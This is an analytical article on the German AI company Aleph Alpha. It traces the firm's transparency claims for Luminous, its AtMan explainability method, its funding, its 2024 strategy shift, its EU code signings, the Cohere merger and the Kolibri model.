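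The EU reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the final Act kept binding duties for model makers. In *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*, Clark (2024) reported that Andrulis thought earlier drafts were "much worse" but still expected high compliance costs. Six days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) had reported his concern that the Act would divert founders' energy from innovation. By then the company had announced more than $500 million in funding, so the previous May's comparison with OpenAI was out of date.

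### What Aleph Alpha disclosed about Luminous

In June 2023, two months after Aleph Alpha launched its explanation feature, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten providers against the European Parliament's draft. The Stanford researchers used the 12 of the draft's 22 requirements for foundation models that they could assess from public information, and gave up to four points for each. Although Aleph Alpha sold transparency, it came last with 5 points out of 48, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Anthropic had 7, and the open model BLOOM led with 36.

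The researchers gave these points for publishing information on matters such as training data, energy use and testing. None of the 12 requirements concerned explaining an output, so AtMan could not raise Aleph Alpha's score. The score shows how little outsiders could learn about Luminous while Aleph Alpha was advertising transparency. It is not a legal verdict, because the researchers wrote their own scoring rules for a draft that later changed, and a provider may have had documents that it did not publish.

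Dingemanse of the European Open Source AI Index recounts that by May 2024 Luminous was near the top of another Stanford ranking, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index counts how many of 100 kinds of information a developer has disclosed, and for the 2024 edition developers could submit reports containing new information. The improvement probably reflects additional disclosure, though the two rankings used different questions.

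A high rank of this kind does not mean that outsiders can inspect the model. To do that, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a company can keep private while describing its data and tests at length. Bommasani and colleagues had already given Google's PaLM 2, a closed model, 11 of 12 points for disclosures about deployment. Readers mostly have to trust that such disclosures are accurate.

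In February 2025, Dingemanse, who had been unable to find the model, wrote that Luminous was "certainly not a transparent" one. This criticism was correct about access. *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* (Lüber, 2024), a profile of the founder, had claimed that Aleph Alpha kept its code publicly accessible, but the public AtMan code does not include Luminous.

Dingemanse also wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model, and suggested that it might have been a white-label service, with another company's model running under Aleph Alpha's name. The article offers no evidence for this speculation. Luminous did work, since people outside the company, such as the blogger Nils Durner, had used it. AtMan also makes the white-label theory less likely, because it needs access to the model's internals, which a service that only takes prompts and returns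 text does not provide. That access doesn't prove who trained the model, because a company can also get it by licensing someone else's weights.

### Signing the Code of Practice

In 2025 Aleph Alpha signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model makers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its tone had changed since 2023. In its blog post *A Signature and a Stance*, the company wrote that "progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them". It said it had contributed to the draft at the invitation of the EU's AI Office. It praised the Code for transparency towards authorities and the companies that build on a model, for enforcement through dialogue, and for obligations that scale with the provider's size. The last point addresses Andrulis's earlier complaint about the burden on small companies.

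Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha planned to sign only two of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright. It left out the chapter on systemic risk, which concerns the most advanced models, because it no longer aimed to build any. The transparency chapter commits signatories to documentation. Under the copyright chapter, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, signatories should not get around technical barriers to copying, and their crawlers must avoid websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent, large-scale infringers.

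In return, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork for them. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the Code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

Aleph Alpha presented the values behind the Code as "what sets Aleph Alpha apart". But the European Commission also lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere as signatories, so signing did not distinguish a European supplier from an American one. Aleph Alpha's post gives model cards (short descriptions of a model's properties and limits), source-available code and detailed documentation as examples of the company's transparency. It does not mention AtMan or explanations of outputs.

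In 2026 the company signed another code, on marking AI-generated content. Körner announced the signature in a blog post, *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*, as confirmation of the company's commitment to "explainable, sovereign, and responsible AI". The marks identify a text as AI-generated but do not explain how the model arrived at it.

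## Why did Aleph Alpha stop competing on frontier models, and what became of its explanations?

Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the most capable models in 2024, when it was selling very little and customers could get good models for free. It turned to software that runs its own and other companies' models. It kept training models, though, and released a new one, Kolibri, in October 2026. AtMan remained in the documentation of the new software, but the company came to base its case for trusting its models mainly on where and how it trains them.

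### The 2023 funding round

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced an investment of more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. The following June the blogger Thomas Knüwer called the round a fairy tale. In July the business press reported its breakdown, and Aleph Alpha responded by giving details to the magazine Gründerszene. About 110 million euros was equity, 300 million euros was research funding for a subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research, and 60 million euros was promised orders.

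These amounts add up to 470 million euros, or roughly $500 million at the time, which is consistent with the company's total. But calling it all "investment" was generous, because less than a quarter of the money bought shares, and the company still had to do work to earn the money from orders.

The accounts for 2023 looked worse. Aleph Alpha had aimed for sales of $6 million but took in less than one million euros and lost 18.9 million euros. The explanation feature had been available since April, so it cannot have earned much in its first eight months. This is only weak evidence that customers did not want it, because ministries and banks buy slowly. The company was not about to go bankrupt, since the equity alone would have covered losses of that size for more than five years, but it had much less money than the laboratories it had set out to rival.

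### The change of strategy in 2024

In August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a software platform for building and running AI applications. Customers could run it in their own data centres, in the cloud or in both, so they could keep sensitive data on their own machines and send the rest to the cloud at busy times. They could use Aleph Alpha's models or other companies', including free ones.

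The company released two models of its own with the platform, both versions of Pharia-1 with seven billion parameters. It trained them from scratch on seven languages and published the weights and training code for non-commercial use. In *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM*, Aleph Alpha called the models "transparent and compliant" and pointed to carefully curated training data. A headline of 28 August on Techzine's *aleph alpha* page went further and described them as fully compliant with the AI Act, which was premature because the Act's duties for such models did not apply until a year later.

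In September the founder, Jonas Andrulis, explained the new strategy to Bloomberg. In a remark that Dingemanse quotes, he said that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model", and added that it did not justify the investment.

Weak sales are the best-documented cause. The accounts show how low they were, and Andrulis's remark was about return on investment, not technical failure.

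The evidence for competition from free models is indirect but fairly strong. Aleph Alpha advertised PhariaAI as having "no vendor lock-in", which would have been an odd thing to offer if customers had wanted only its own models. It also claimed only that Pharia-1 matched the latest open models of similar size, and a customer has little reason to pay for a model that equals a free one. The company later built a family of models on a free one, Meta's Llama 3.1, according to the model card for its *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*.

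The role of training costs is harder to judge. Andrulis complained in 2023 about the funding gap with OpenAI, and a company with 110 million euros in equity could not have kept up with the largest laboratories for long. But Kolibri shows that training a smaller model from scratch was still affordable two years later. Most likely, costs ruled out frontier models, free models made less capable ones hard to sell, and poor sales made this hard to dispute.

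### AtMan after Luminous

Explanations were still part of the sales pitch in August 2024. Aleph Alpha put "LLM explainability and compliance" in the headline of the PhariaAI announcement and listed explainability among the developer tools. By February 2025, as Dingemanse noticed, it had marked Luminous as deprecated, which usually means that a supplier advises against using a product and may withdraw it. (In Aleph Alpha's *Overview* of Pharia-1, the company assures customers that it does not deprecate released versions of old model generations when newer ones appear.)

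AtMan outlasted Luminous because Aleph Alpha carried it over to its new platform, PhariaAI. In January 2026 the PhariaAI documentation still described AtMan, with the same cheese, pizza and guitar examples. The company also told customers that a large contribution from the prompt was "a good indication of the quality of the reply". That claim is too strong, because a reply can rely heavily on a source and still misstate it.

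The guide does not list the models that support AtMan. The method should work on most open-weight transformers, and Lan and colleagues ran an adapted version on Llama 3.1. But the software that runs the model has to allow AtMan to change the attention scores, which another company's API normally does not. PhariaAI customers are free to choose a different model, but they may lose the explanations if they do.

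In 2023 Aleph Alpha said that AtMan would show which passages contradicted an answer. By March 2026 its research page, *Pioneering Sovereign, Human-Centric AI*, referred more cautiously to "potentially contradicting observations" that "may hint at a complex context". The new wording is vague, but it is closer to what a negative score means. The page also listed AtMan among seven research highlights and described Lab 1141, a team of doctoral students and postdocs that the company set up with the Technical University of Darmstadt to make AI explainable. Aleph Alpha was still working on explainability, though by then the subject was easier to find under research than in the company's product announcements.

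### Deiseroth's later research

Deiseroth's own work moved on to how models split text. An ordinary tokenizer has a fixed list of words and word pieces, which its developers fit to a collection of texts. If a customer's language or technical vocabulary differs much from those texts, the tokenizer breaks it into many small fragments. The model then needs more steps to process the same sentence and learns less from it.

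T-FREE, the 2024 paper that Deiseroth led, removes the list. It breaks each word into overlapping groups of three characters and represents the word by a pattern built from those groups. With a marker at each end, "burger" has six groups and "burgers" has seven, and they share five. The two words therefore have similar representations from the start, whereas an ordinary tokenizer may give them unrelated entries. According to Aleph Alpha, the design cuts the parameters in the embedding layers by more than 85% while performing competitively.

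The 2025 paper by Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues describes another way to reach the same goal. One part of the network reads the characters of a word and combines them into a single vector. A larger middle part processes these word vectors, and a third part spells out the next word character by character. The company says this method handles typing errors and new languages better.

On 22 January 2025 Aleph Alpha (2025) made tokenizer-free models the centre of its strategy. At Davos it announced a partnership with the chip maker AMD and the Schwarz Group's technology division, and said the new architecture could cut training costs for Finnish by 70%. That figure came from the company's own comparison on a single machine, which does not show how a full-sized model would perform. Kolibri, the company's main model in 2026, did not use this line of research, which had followed AtMan. It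 went back to a tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 128,000 entries designed to keep German compound words together.

Deiseroth also led a paper on Divergent Token Metrics, a way of testing compressed models. Compression saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, but the usual average scores can hide the damage this does. The metrics instead measure where the compressed model's tokens start to differ from the original's.

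Deiseroth later worked on training data. Unity's *Aleph-Alpha*, a dataset page for users of a research computing cluster, lists him last of eight authors on *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (2025), a position that often goes to the senior researcher. The paper uses models to select good German web text and to write more text for training. Aleph Alpha prepared Kolibri's training data in a similar way, so this work probably influenced Kolibri more than AtMan did.

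The latest dated link between Deiseroth and the company is Kolibri's technical report of October 2026. *I play of the cello* (2026), an unrelated paper on multilingual models, cites the report with Deiseroth among more than 60 authors. The names are alphabetical, so their order doesn't show who did what. Deiseroth was very probably still at Aleph Alpha for at least part of Kolibri's development, although research papers sometimes credit people who have already left.

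### New leadership and the sale to Cohere

Andrulis was still chief executive at the Davos announcement in January 2025. By June 2026, Europe Alternatives' directory page *Aleph Alpha* listed Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri as managing directors. The other founder, Samuel Weinbach, stayed on as co-chief research officer.

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells language models to businesses and governments, announced that they would combine. They called the deal a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) cites a source familiar with the deal who said that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The Financial Times put the value of the combined company at around $20 billion. According to Europe Alternatives, Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. If both figures are right,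 the deal values Aleph Alpha at about $2 billion.

That is a lot for a company with so little recorded revenue. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) reports annual recurring revenue of $240 million for Cohere, compared with Aleph Alpha's sales of under one million euros in 2023. The comparison is unfair to Aleph Alpha because its figure is three years older. Cohere was presumably paying as much for German customers, researchers and the Schwarz Group's support as for existing sales. Schwarz pledged 500 million euros for the combined company's next funding round, and its cloud service, STACKIT, already sold PhariaAI as a subscription.

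The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. According to Cohere, the combined company will use the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with Heidelberg as a research centre. Scheer is to become its chief operating officer and Weinbach its chief research officer. The deal still needed final regulatory approvals when they signed, and the companies expected to complete it later that year.

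### Kolibri

On 3 October 2026, 17 days after the signing, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a model for German and English. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) summarises its 189-page technical report and its model card. Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion of them for each token, through a design called a mixture of experts. Each of its 50 layers contains 384 small sub-networks, from which a router picks six for each token, and one additional sub-network that processes every token. Kolibri therefore does less than half as much computation per token as a seven-billion-parameter model such as Pharia-1, but it still has to keep all its parameters in memory, which takes about 78 gigabytes.

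Aleph Alpha trained the model from scratch on about 24 trillion tokens with 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, reports that the first 20 trillion tokens took 21 days. That is about 387,000 processor-hours. At an assumed five dollars per processor-hour, this stage would have cost around two million dollars, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

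Aleph Alpha gave up competing on frontier models in 2024 but kept training models. Dingemanse described the change that September as a turn "away from creating their own models". 中财网 was more accurate when, just before Kolibri appeared, it was still reporting a move from frontier models to software. Training Kolibri took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the common rule of thumb of multiplying active parameters by training tokens and by six. The AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵, twenty times as much.

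In both languages, Kolibri beat every other model of its size in Aleph Alpha's own tests. It scored 96.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 85.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These are good results for a model that is so cheap to run, but by late 2026 AIME no longer separated the strongest models from merely good ones. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) concluded that Kolibri was not the best open-weight reasoning model and that its advantages were its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

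Neither Kumar nor TestingCatalog lists AtMan, or any other way of scoring the parts of a prompt, among Kolibri's features. Aleph Alpha has given different reasons for trusting each generation of its models.

| Model | Access to the weights | Main reasons given for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Luminous, as sold in 2023 | Private | AtMan scores for individual outputs |
| Pharia-1, August 2024 | Public, non-commercial use only | Curated data, compliance with EU law, published training code |
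| Kolibri, October 2026 | Public, commercial use allowed | Training in Europe under European law, customer control, training to decline answers without evidence |

AtMan would also work less well on Kolibri than on Luminous. The method already handled repeated information poorly, and with Kolibri repetition would be normal. Kolibri can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text often repeats important facts from the prompt. If AtMan suppressed the original passage, the model could still use the repeated fact, and the passage would score close to zero.

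In 2023 Aleph Alpha said that its explanation feature could withhold answers that lacked a trustworthy source, but the feature only returned scores. The company later trained its Kolibri model itself to hold back when evidence is missing. It used examples of declined answers and a procedure called Merlin-Arthur, a name from complexity theory, where Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it. According to TestingCatalog, Kolibri avoided a wrong answer on 44% of the items in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, up from 14.8% for its predecessor, Kolibri Origin.

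That is a large improvement, but it still leaves wrong answers on 56%. This kind of training also gives users nothing to inspect, whereas an AtMan score, though it could mislead, at least pointed to a passage they could read.

The company's other argument is sovereignty. It says it built Kolibri in Germany and trained it in Germany and Finland "with no foreign control". This may be accurate about the training, but by then Aleph Alpha had agreed to join a group that Cohere's shareholders would mostly own. The Apache 2.0 licence gives customers better protection, because it lets a ministry download the weights, run them on its own servers and keep using them whoever owns the company.

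Kumar reports that Aleph Alpha also used foreign models to prepare its training data: Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web text, Mistral-NeMo to rephrase German text, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label data for its quality filters. The company then filtered the data for political bias, which it had measured in Chinese models. Aleph Alpha discloses all this in the model card, which is useful to customers who want to know what went into a model.

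Aleph Alpha also promises, misleadingly, that with Kolibri "compliance comes as an inherited property". A model maker can pass on good documentation and lawfully obtained data, but a bank that uses Kolibri to assess loan applications would still have its own duties under the AI Act, including explaining its decisions to the people they affect.
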